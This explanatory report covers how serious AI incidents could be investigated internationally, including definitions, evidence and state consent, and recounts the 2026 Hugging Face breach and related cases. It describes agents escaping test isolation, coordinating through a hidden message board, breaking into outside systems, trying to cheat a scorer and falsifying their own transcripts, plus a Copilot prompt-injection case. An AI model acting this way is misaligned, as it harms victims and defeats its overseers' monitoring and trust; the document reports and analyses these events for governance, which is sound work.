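# International Investigation of Serious AI Incidents and the Need for State Consent

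## What is a serious AI incident, and what does it take to investigate one?

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to grave harm or a grave breach of security. In an international investigation, a body that several states have set up or accepted collects and tests evidence to establish what happened and why. States have created such bodies for other dangers, including chemical weapons and violations of the laws of war. International investigation of AI incidents became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when models from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computers during tests, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) recounts. In such a case, the developer, the data centre and the victim may be in different countries, and most of the evidence is held by a company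 in a state that may refuse to share it.

In a hypothetical case, a company in state A sells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating other software, with little supervision) to maintain hospital databases, and runs it on rented servers in state B. The agent deletes a hospital's medication records and their backups in state C. Nurses work from memory, and two patients die of wrong doses. State A is the host state, where the developer, its staff and its records are. State C is the affected state, where the harm occurs. State B's only connection to the incident is the servers, which hold some of the evidence.

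### What the definitions cover

For the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, sort events by whether the harm has already happened. An "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to harm, and near misses belong here. An "AI incident" has led to it. The incident becomes a serious one if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system results, directly or indirectly, in any of four things:

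- a death, or serious harm to health;
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a serious violation of human rights, or a serious breach of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines a "serious incident" using almost the same four categories. Perset and Aranda aligned their text with the Union's draft. The definitions differ in the last two categories. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the rights category covers any infringement of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", whether or not it is serious, and the last category omits harm to communities.

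If a hiring system rejects one applicant in Lyon because of her ethnicity, that is a serious incident under a literal reading of the AI Act. On the OECD's scale it is an AI incident, though hardly a serious one. If a shift-planning system in Brazil deprives thousands of workers of the rest breaks that Brazilian law guarantees, the OECD definition can cover it, because labour rights under any applicable law count. The AI Act's definition does not cover it unless somebody's health suffers, because those workers have no rights under Union law that the system could infringe.

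EU officials have tried to close the first gap. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns high-risk systems such as hiring tools and credit scoring, would require providers to report only infringements that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, so the case of the single applicant would again go unreported. But the draft also creates a different gap, because it excludes harm from users' wrong and unexpected use of a system, whereas Perset and Aranda count intentional misuse.

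The deaths in state C satisfy both definitions. The lost records probably do too, because the draft guidance lists unrecoverable patient data as an example of irreversible disruption. Security breaches fit much less well. A power cut that engineers repair in four days falls outside the infrastructure category in both definitions because it is reversible. An agent that breaks into a company's network, reads confidential files and leaves everything running is even harder to classify, although the OECD does treat an organisation's financial and reputational losses as harm to property. This doubt has practical effects. OpenAI sent the Commission a report on one 2026 incident, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). It sent no formal report on another, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, whose reporter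 adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act did cover the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face but may not cover the next such event.

American state law, by contrast, can cover events that have not yet harmed anyone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, counts it as an incident when a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, outside any test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition. An international body would have to choose between these approaches before it could say which events it may investigate, and a definition that requires deaths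 would exclude most of the warning signs.

### Five activities that are easy to confuse

Reporting an incident means telling an authority that it occurred. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a standard international report with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, reduced from 88 in four existing databases and frameworks. It leaves detailed information about causes to any further guidelines that countries want to add. The AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, ten days if somebody has died, and two if the incident has irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Legislators have since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Providers of the most capable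 general-purpose models have a separate duty to report, which the Commission has had powers to enforce since August 2026.

An investigation has to test rival explanations against evidence, which a form with 29 fields cannot do. Under the AI Act, the company itself investigates first. It must do so without delay, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's examples of such changes include software updates to the components involved, overwritten training data and modified log files. The rule is sensible, but it depends on the good faith of the company, which has the most to lose. An outside investigator who arrives later may receive the company's reconstruction of events along with, or instead of, the original evidence.

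Attribution is a finding of who was responsible. An inquiry into the hospital deaths could stop short of attribution, after establishing that the agent mistook the live database for a copy, that the developer had recently removed a confirmation step, and that the hospital had given the agent more permissions than it needed. Air accident investigators stop at that point because, under their rules, assigning blame is not a purpose of the investigation. Attribution is unusually hard with AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which one firm supplies the model, another builds the product and a third deploys it. Even a conclusive finding against the developer would not settle whether state A was responsible, since international law does not ordinarily treat a private company's conduct as the conduct of its host state.

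Adjudication is the job of courts and tribunals, which apply the law to the facts and issue a binding judgment. They may rely on an investigator's findings or reject them.

Verifying treaty compliance means checking whether a state has kept a promise it made. Nuclear inspectors, for example, count material at plants where nothing has gone wrong. The hospital in state C can lose its records even if A, B and C all honour every treaty they have signed, and an inspectorate mandated only to verify compliance would then have no reason to investigate.

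### The evidence, and how long it lasts

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where analysts trace an accident back through a chain of causes. It identifies three kinds of cause. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as training that rewarded speed over caution. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous request, excessive permissions, or a "prompt injection", which is text an attacker plants for the agent to read and mistake for an instruction. Cognitive errors are failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, and the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind. Any of the three could have produced the same empty database in state C.

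An example from Ezell and colleagues shows how little an outsider can determine. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and published advisories, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from these whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden commands as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. The two defects need different remedies. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the logs of what the model read and wrote, its reasoning traces (the working that a model writes out before it acts), and the records of how Microsoft changed its defences.

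The table follows their inventory of evidence and adds staff testimony.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: prompts, reasoning traces, outputs, actions, times | The order of events and where the agent went wrong | The developer and the firm that deploys the agent, often on a cloud company's servers | Routine deletion, sometimes after 30 days; some contracts prevent storage altogether |
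| The exact model version and its settings | Whether the failure recurs when investigators rerun it | The developer | An update can replace it at any time |
| System documentation and change logs | Training methods, safeguards, recent alterations | The developer | No fixed period; it may never have existed in full |
| Tool records: database calls, web pages visited, permissions, errors | What the agent did to other systems | The developer, the tool's supplier and the user | The tool's state changes with its next use, and web pages change without notice |
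| Staff testimony | What the company knew, and why it made its choices | Current and former employees, mostly in the host state | Memories fade and people change jobs |

Activity logs are kept for the shortest time. When Ezell and colleagues checked in May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. These periods may have changed since, but storage costs and users' privacy are still reasons to keep them short. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation looks likely, and keep logs for longer where an agent handles money or other sensitive matters. When they wrote, no general law required developers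 to do this, and they concede that a full investigation may be impossible where a customer has a zero-retention contract.

Late discovery makes the loss of evidence worse. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If the hospital in state C had noticed missing records only after six weeks, logs kept for 30 days would already have been deleted. Sidhu and colleagues also stress that no single organisation sees everything, because the traces of an incident are spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the firms that build on a model. The memory systems that let agents carry information between tasks may not record enough to trace a decision to its source.

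Even complete access would not guarantee an answer. To rerun an incident, investigators need the same model version in the same software environment. In grave cases they also need to examine the model's internal workings, which developers guard as their most valuable secret. Reasoning traces help, but a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Although OpenAI had full access to its own logs and engineers, it could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly.

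Testimony matters partly because an engineer may remember a warning that no document records. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has opened a channel through which developers' staff can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security. An international body would need a similar channel, and it would need the host state not to punish people who used it.

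### Why an investigator needs the state's permission

Most of that evidence is out of state C's reach. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. A state's laws can still apply to people and companies abroad. The AI Act, for example, binds any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. But an EU inspector still needs state A's permission to enter an office there and copy a server.

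International bodies have only the powers that states have given them. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in 1996, when it declined to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether the use of nuclear weapons would be lawful. The Court reasoned that states had created the organisation to deal with health, and that the legality of weapons lay outside that task.

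Investigators may not always need the host state's consent to obtain evidence from a cooperative company, since a developer can usually hand over its own logs if no law of that state forbids it. But an international commission has no police or courts of its own, so if a company refuses to cooperate, the commission cannot compel witnesses or seize disks. A host state that consents lets the investigators in and can also use its domestic legal powers to enforce their requests.

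### Three points at which a state can refuse

Suppose states negotiate a treaty to create an AI incident commission. A state can first refuse by not joining. A treaty binds only its parties, so if C has joined and A has not, the commission can examine the hospital's network records and interview the nurses. It can probably establish that the agent issued the command that deleted the records. But it has no right to the developer's reasoning traces or change logs, so it may never learn why the agent issued that command.

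Even if A has joined, the commission may still lack competence, the legal authority to conduct an inquiry into this event. Some treaties require a party to opt in to competence by a separate declaration, while others presume acceptance unless a party opts out by declaration. A state that accepts competence before any incident gives advance consent to a whole class of future inquiries. If A has not done so, the commission must ask for case-by-case consent after the patients have died. By then A's government knows which company is under suspicion and what it might lose from an inquiry, and the logs are approaching their deletion date. Five weeks of deliberation could have the same effect as a refusal.

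The last point is access, the practical ability to reach sites, records, systems and witnesses. Even if State A accepted the commission's competence years ago, it may still delay the inspectors' visas, classify the model's internals on national security grounds, or allow interviews only with an official in the room. Any of this might breach the treaty, and the commission could say so publicly, but it would still lack the logs it needs for the investigation.

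State B faces all three choices separately. If the developer can retrieve its logs from its own offices, A's cooperation may be enough without B's. But the data centre's operator may hold records that the developer does not, such as network traffic and the machines' login history. If B never joined the treaty, those records stay in B regardless of what A has agreed to.

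## Who investigated the AI incidents of 2026 that crossed borders?

When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, no international body had the authority to investigate why. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI only assesses existing research. OpenAI investigated itself and invited three outside researchers to study part of the evidence. The FBI learned of the breach, and state attorneys general, members of Congress and a federal regulator made demands or inquiries. As of early October, the outsiders who had read the agents' records could not require OpenAI to provide more. The officials with the power to do so had published no known findings.

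### How the breach unfolded

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that developers around the world share. It has French founders but is an American company, like OpenAI. The United States was therefore both the host state and, for the main victim, the affected state. The case should have been easy, since one government had authority over both companies.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

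In the technical report it published on August 26, OpenAI traces the trouble to May 8, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that it could not finish without internet access, which it did not have. The agent tried to get out through an internal service that supplied software packages, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later an agent with a similar problem left a note in the same service, asking whether any other agent had the file it needed. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By May 26 agents had reached the internet, partly with information from the board, and an internal team noticed around that time. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that OpenAI later conceded it had not understood the implications.

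On June 26 agents gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the service failed under the agents' traffic. Responders then found the intrusion, took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents had built a new message board and found another way onto the internet.

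On July 10 an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Between July 11 and July 13 agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut them off.

Hugging Face, the victim, went public first, announcing in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on July 19, connected it with Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed it on July 21. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI recognised its own agent only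 after Hugging Face's announcement of July 16, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Reuters*. Hugging Face could stop the attack and begin to reconstruct it from its own servers, but it could not learn why the agents had attacked, because that evidence was in OpenAI's logs.

### OpenAI's investigation of itself

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to investigate. It could question its own staff and read the records it had kept, and it brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The investigation produced a 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

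OpenAI was more candid in the report than a company under pressure had to be. Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from it, including the June 27 advice to let the test continue, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its headline from those passages. But the report concentrates on technical lessons. OpenAI writes that the significance of the message board was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, and that it is separately reviewing how it handles such cases. The report leaves out who had the warning and why it did not reach the right people.

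OpenAI also revised its account during the investigation. Its first statement described a single major intrusion (OpenAI, 2026). A week later, the company added that the agents had used exposed credentials on four accounts at four other services during the same incident, and on a few more accounts during other tests. Such revisions are normal while an investigation is under way, but outsiders could not tell whether the list was complete because OpenAI had compiled it itself.

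### Three researchers and six days

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research studies how to keep control of them. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. Their findings are in METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators' authority came entirely from a July 29 agreement with OpenAI, which limited them to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct. OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered. Fortune reported it as July 7 to July 13, but METR gives it as June 26 to July 13, while acknowledging that nearly everything the team read dated from July 7 or later.

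The reviewers could not compel anyone to cooperate. OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' unedited written reasoning. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it quickly. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

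Much of this began with tasks that no agent could complete. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents given such targets looked for ways to deceive the automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer for any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

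This differs from what OpenAI had told the public. In its July statement, OpenAI said the models were trying to get the test's solutions, and in its August report it still described agents that inferred Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. If METR is right, the agents could already produce the answers, and securing the answer keys better would not have removed their reason to attack. An outside review with no legal powers had changed both the explanation of the incident and the likely remedy.

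The reviewers also found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, which should worry any future investigator. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent made the record show one command while a different one ran. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer rather than people. But by July 19 agents had also obtained administrator rights over a cluster running the service that hosted the message board. On July 20, OpenAI made the copy of the board that METR read. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the board before then, but says it cannot rule this out.

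### What the reviewers could not see

The team's access grew over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Until then, the reviewers had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage in a collective project. It was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had assigned work to hundreds of others. A report written after the planned two days would probably have included this mistake.

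The reviewers still could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The reviewers also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for each dataset. Their agreement excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the intrusion into OpenAI's own network after July 13, the quality of the safeguards, OpenAI's response, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR had argued for going further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes its proposal, in which investigators would try to trace misconduct to particular training runs and test whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the causes. METR thought this could take weeks or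 months.

Some of the evidence was missing. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for failing to preserve about 10% of the logs. METR, whose account is less damning, estimates that its transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. It attributes the gap partly to resets of the agents' working environments, which wiped recent history. METR could not say how many transcripts had been cut short, or why a large group of agents all stopped at once early on July 12.

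Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), so the team gave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. The reading agents missed data and invented differences between datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and one summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. METR did not catch any of the reading agents lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

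OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. It limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 passages, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. As a safeguard, METR stated on the first page that, apart from the redactions mentioned in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. This statement is useful, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about material they cannot see. In a footnote, METR admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Investigators who depend on developers for future invitations have a reason to be gentle, and METR deserves some credit for disclosing this.

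### Officials who could demand evidence

Hugging Face had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed anything, according to the Reuters account in The Indian Express. The FBI had the strongest powers of anyone involved because it can obtain search warrants and subpoenas through prosecutors and courts, but it has made little visible use of them. It declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities about the matter. A criminal investigation may also be poorly suited to the case. American computer crime law mainly covers intentional break-ins, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. If prosecutors bring no charges, their evidence may never become public.

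*15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general sent OpenAI a formal legal notice to preserve every record of the breach, including any notes that an agent had left for "future versions of itself" on escaping its controls. The report appeared on August 4, three weeks after the attack ended. Such a notice doesn't give the states access to the records, but it makes destroying them later legally risky, which matters because ordinary logs can be lost within a month. State consumer protection laws generally let attorneys general demand documents as a next step.

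Members of Congress mostly wrote letters. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked for a briefing, concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time. A letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked for the logs and called for a full congressional investigation. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, got a reply on August 31 and judged it insufficient because OpenAI had still not released the logs. The reply had referred him to OpenAI's own publications and to the METR and Redwood review, according to the follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026). OpenAI had set the scope of that review.

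Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has a stronger position because he chairs the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. In a letter of September 9, he asked OpenAI 16 questions and requested answers and documents by October 1. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind the leadership's decisions, which METR's agreement had left out. Hawley called it "reckless" to continue testing after staff had seen agents misbehave. He also objected that the reviewers could not query the main model and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). His complaint about the redactions is fair, but his best evidence for the charge of recklessness is OpenAI's own timeline, because the reviewers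 never examined when the company knew about the misbehavior.

A company does not have to answer a senator's letter. If OpenAI withheld the documents, Hawley would need a subpoena, which depends on the Senate's rules and usually on colleagues' support. OpenAI responded publicly that it had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report". On the same day, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models' risks.

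The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce the demand. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it. Even if the FTC now examines what happened in July, it usually asks whether a company broke the law, and a case can end in a settlement that doesn't explain the cause.

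### The demand for a government inquiry

None of these officials had the job of publicly explaining the accident. On July 25 Delangue asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces so that researchers everywhere could study them. Five days later a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI led the letter. MeriTalk reported that the groups wanted the government to work with independent auditors to establish how the breach had occurred, whether existing safeguards and reporting channels were adequate, and how to prevent another breach.

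An OpenAI spokesperson had already promised a thorough review with external advisers, overseen by the company's Safety and Security Committee, followed by a public technical report. The company kept that promise within about a month and added the review by METR and Redwood. This approach has the advantage of speed. The reviewers were in OpenAI's offices eight days after the company's first disclosure, when a new government commission might still have been hiring staff.

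But in this arrangement the company under investigation decides what the investigation covers. Fortune reported that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the case to a plane crash, after which the public would be furious if the manufacturer limited the scope in this way. METR's own text supports his main point. The reviewers did well on the questions they had, but those questions did not cover the decisions of May and June, when people could still have prevented the attack. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also called the outside investigation incomplete and limited in scope.

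OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In September it urged Congress to adopt mandatory national rules that would include independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Reporting rules alone would not make anyone responsible for investigating incidents.

### The Medicare portal

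In the other case, an OpenAI agent gained access in June 2026 to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia was the affected state and the United States was the host state. A parliamentary hearing in Sydney later considered the incident.

Australian legislators are in a weaker position than Hawley because a parliamentary committee can summon people who are in Australia but cannot enforce a summons against an engineer in California. Australian regulators can do somewhat more. The Privacy Act applies to foreign companies that carry on business in Australia, and the Information Commissioner can require documents from them when investigating a possible breach. Whether that power applies to the Medicare case depends on whether the agent collected personal information.

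A 2024 Australian law also created a Cyber Incident Review Board, which investigates serious cyber incidents, including those involving novel methods, without assigning blame. The board first asks the organisations involved for documents and can then require them to hand the documents over. On paper, this is closer to what the American coalition wanted than anything the United States used after the Hugging Face breach. However, whether a foreign developer complies would depend on how much it wants to keep doing business in Australia.

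Australia would need American help to get evidence that OpenAI would not hand over. Under the two countries' mutual assistance treaty for criminal matters, the request goes through the US government. Since 2024, a newer agreement has let Australian agencies send orders for data directly to American service providers in serious criminal cases. The agreement is a form of advance consent by the host state. But its negotiators were thinking of customers' messages and files, and it probably doesn't cover a developer's records of its own agents in training. Australia could therefore ask OpenAI legally backed questions without being able to check the answers against the original logs.

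### Incidents at other developers

After learning of the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests and announced on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents went back to April, so they had apparently gone unrecognised for up to three months. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, according to Reuters. The public knows about these incidents because Anthropic chose to search its records and publish what it found, and most of the public information about their causes also comes from Anthropic.

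METR notes that other companies' agents have also built improvised message boards, and refers to an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Investigators who see only one developer's records cannot establish whether such cases share a cause, and METR's agreement with OpenAI specifically excluded the question of a wider pattern.

The table sets out the inquiries as they stood in early October 2026.

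| Inquiry | Source of authority | Power to compel | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the Hugging Face breach | Its own decision | Over its own staff and records | 37-page report on August 26 |
| METR and Redwood Research | Agreement with OpenAI | None | 91-page report on August 26, with redactions by OpenAI |
| FBI | Federal criminal law, after Hugging Face's complaint | Warrants and subpoenas, through prosecutors and courts | No known findings |
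| 15 state attorneys general | State law | Notice to preserve records; document demands possible | No known findings |
| House members' letters | The members' own initiative | None | The letters |
| Senator Hawley | Chair of a Senate subcommittee | None by letter; a subpoena would need a further step | The letter and its 16 questions |
| FTC | Federal consumer protection law | Demands for documents and testimony, enforceable in court | No known findings |
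| Australian parliamentary hearing on Medicare | Parliamentary powers | Over witnesses in Australia | No known findings |
| Anthropic on its own tests | Its own decision | Over its own staff and records | Blog post on July 30 |

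## Which United Nations bodies could open an inquiry today?

No United Nations body has a standing mandate to investigate AI incidents, but several of the UN's main organs can set up an inquiry into a particular event. Only the Security Council can order an unwilling state to cooperate with an inquiry. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, can each veto such an order.

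### The scientific panel's brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has come closest so far to an international investigation of an AI incident. Its brief on the Hugging Face breach, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, appeared on September 21, 2026. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, in February 2026, over American objections. Their main task is an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, which informs a Global Dialogue on AI Governance among states. The report must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General launches call for candidates for AI Scientific Panel*.

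The panel may also write briefs on emerging issues, but it has no right to demand documents, logs or interviews. For this brief it drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's review and wider research, so the limits of METR's agreement with OpenAI also restricted the panel's evidence. AI laboratories are free not to engage with the panel, but after the brief came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from laboratories and safety institutes to do so, as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports.

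The panel's central finding is that greater competence usually helps when an AI system fails through ignorance or error, but can make the problem worse when the system is pursuing a goal that conflicts with its users' intentions. The panel treats the breach as a documented example of such a conflict because the agents set out to cheat on a test and went to extreme lengths to hide the evidence, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. It also identified failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026) reports that the panel described the agents' conduct as malicious because they had identified the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning before carrying them out.

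The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It warned only that being able to stop these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. It also said that AI failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This is a good argument for an international investigator, but the panel made no recommendation and reviewed practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as options for governments.

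Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel presented a company's failings as a technical mystery. They cite the panel's remark that "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail". Artifactory was the software service that the agents used as a message board, and OpenAI had decided what the agents could reach from it. They also doubt that an agent's written output is good evidence of a motive. Their criticism is only partly fair. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the "immediate lesson" is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The panel also focused on the agents partly because its evidence contained little about how OpenAI's managers made decisions.

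Critics have also questioned the panel's independence. Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported for the British news site Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed wrote that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response, although Guterres (2026), in *AI panel races against time*, had told the members at their first meeting that conflict-of-interest safeguards would help keep their advice impartial. Other ties were already public. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained from the vote on the appointments and objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped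 manage a state-owned bank.

Governments are also partly to blame, because they could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and instead adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would get rules of procedure, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, member states decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest, and approve the panel's summaries line by line. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* asked whether the AI panel would face similar filtering. That question is partly settled, since the September press release rules out any UN review or approval of the findings.

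Ties to donors do not make the brief wrong, and readers can check its account of the breach against METR's report. But if investigators had seen confidential logs, readers could not check their work this way, and the investigators' interests would matter much more.

### The 1991 rule on consent

The Declaration on Fact-finding, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1991 as resolution 46/59, sets out the UN's general rules for inquiries. It covers any activity designed to obtain detailed knowledge of the facts that a UN organ needs to deal with a dispute or situation affecting peace and security. Fact-finding should be comprehensive, objective, impartial and timely, and a mission's report should present only factual findings.

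Paragraph 6 allows a mission to enter a state's territory only with that state's prior consent, "subject to the relevant provisions of the Charter". The qualification preserves the Security Council's power to issue binding orders. A state should consider a request in good time and announce its decision without delay, but the Declaration sets no deadline. A state that refuses should give its reasons if it thinks this appropriate, and should keep the possibility of admitting the mission under review.

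The Declaration is not binding, but its rule on consent largely restates what the UN Charter already implies. The rule applies only to missions to a state's territory, so a UN team could still interview former employees in another country.

### The Security Council and the veto

Under Article 34 of the UN Charter, the Security Council may investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction, to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace if it continues. Friction is a low threshold, and an incident in which a foreign company's AI agent disabled a hospital network could well meet it.

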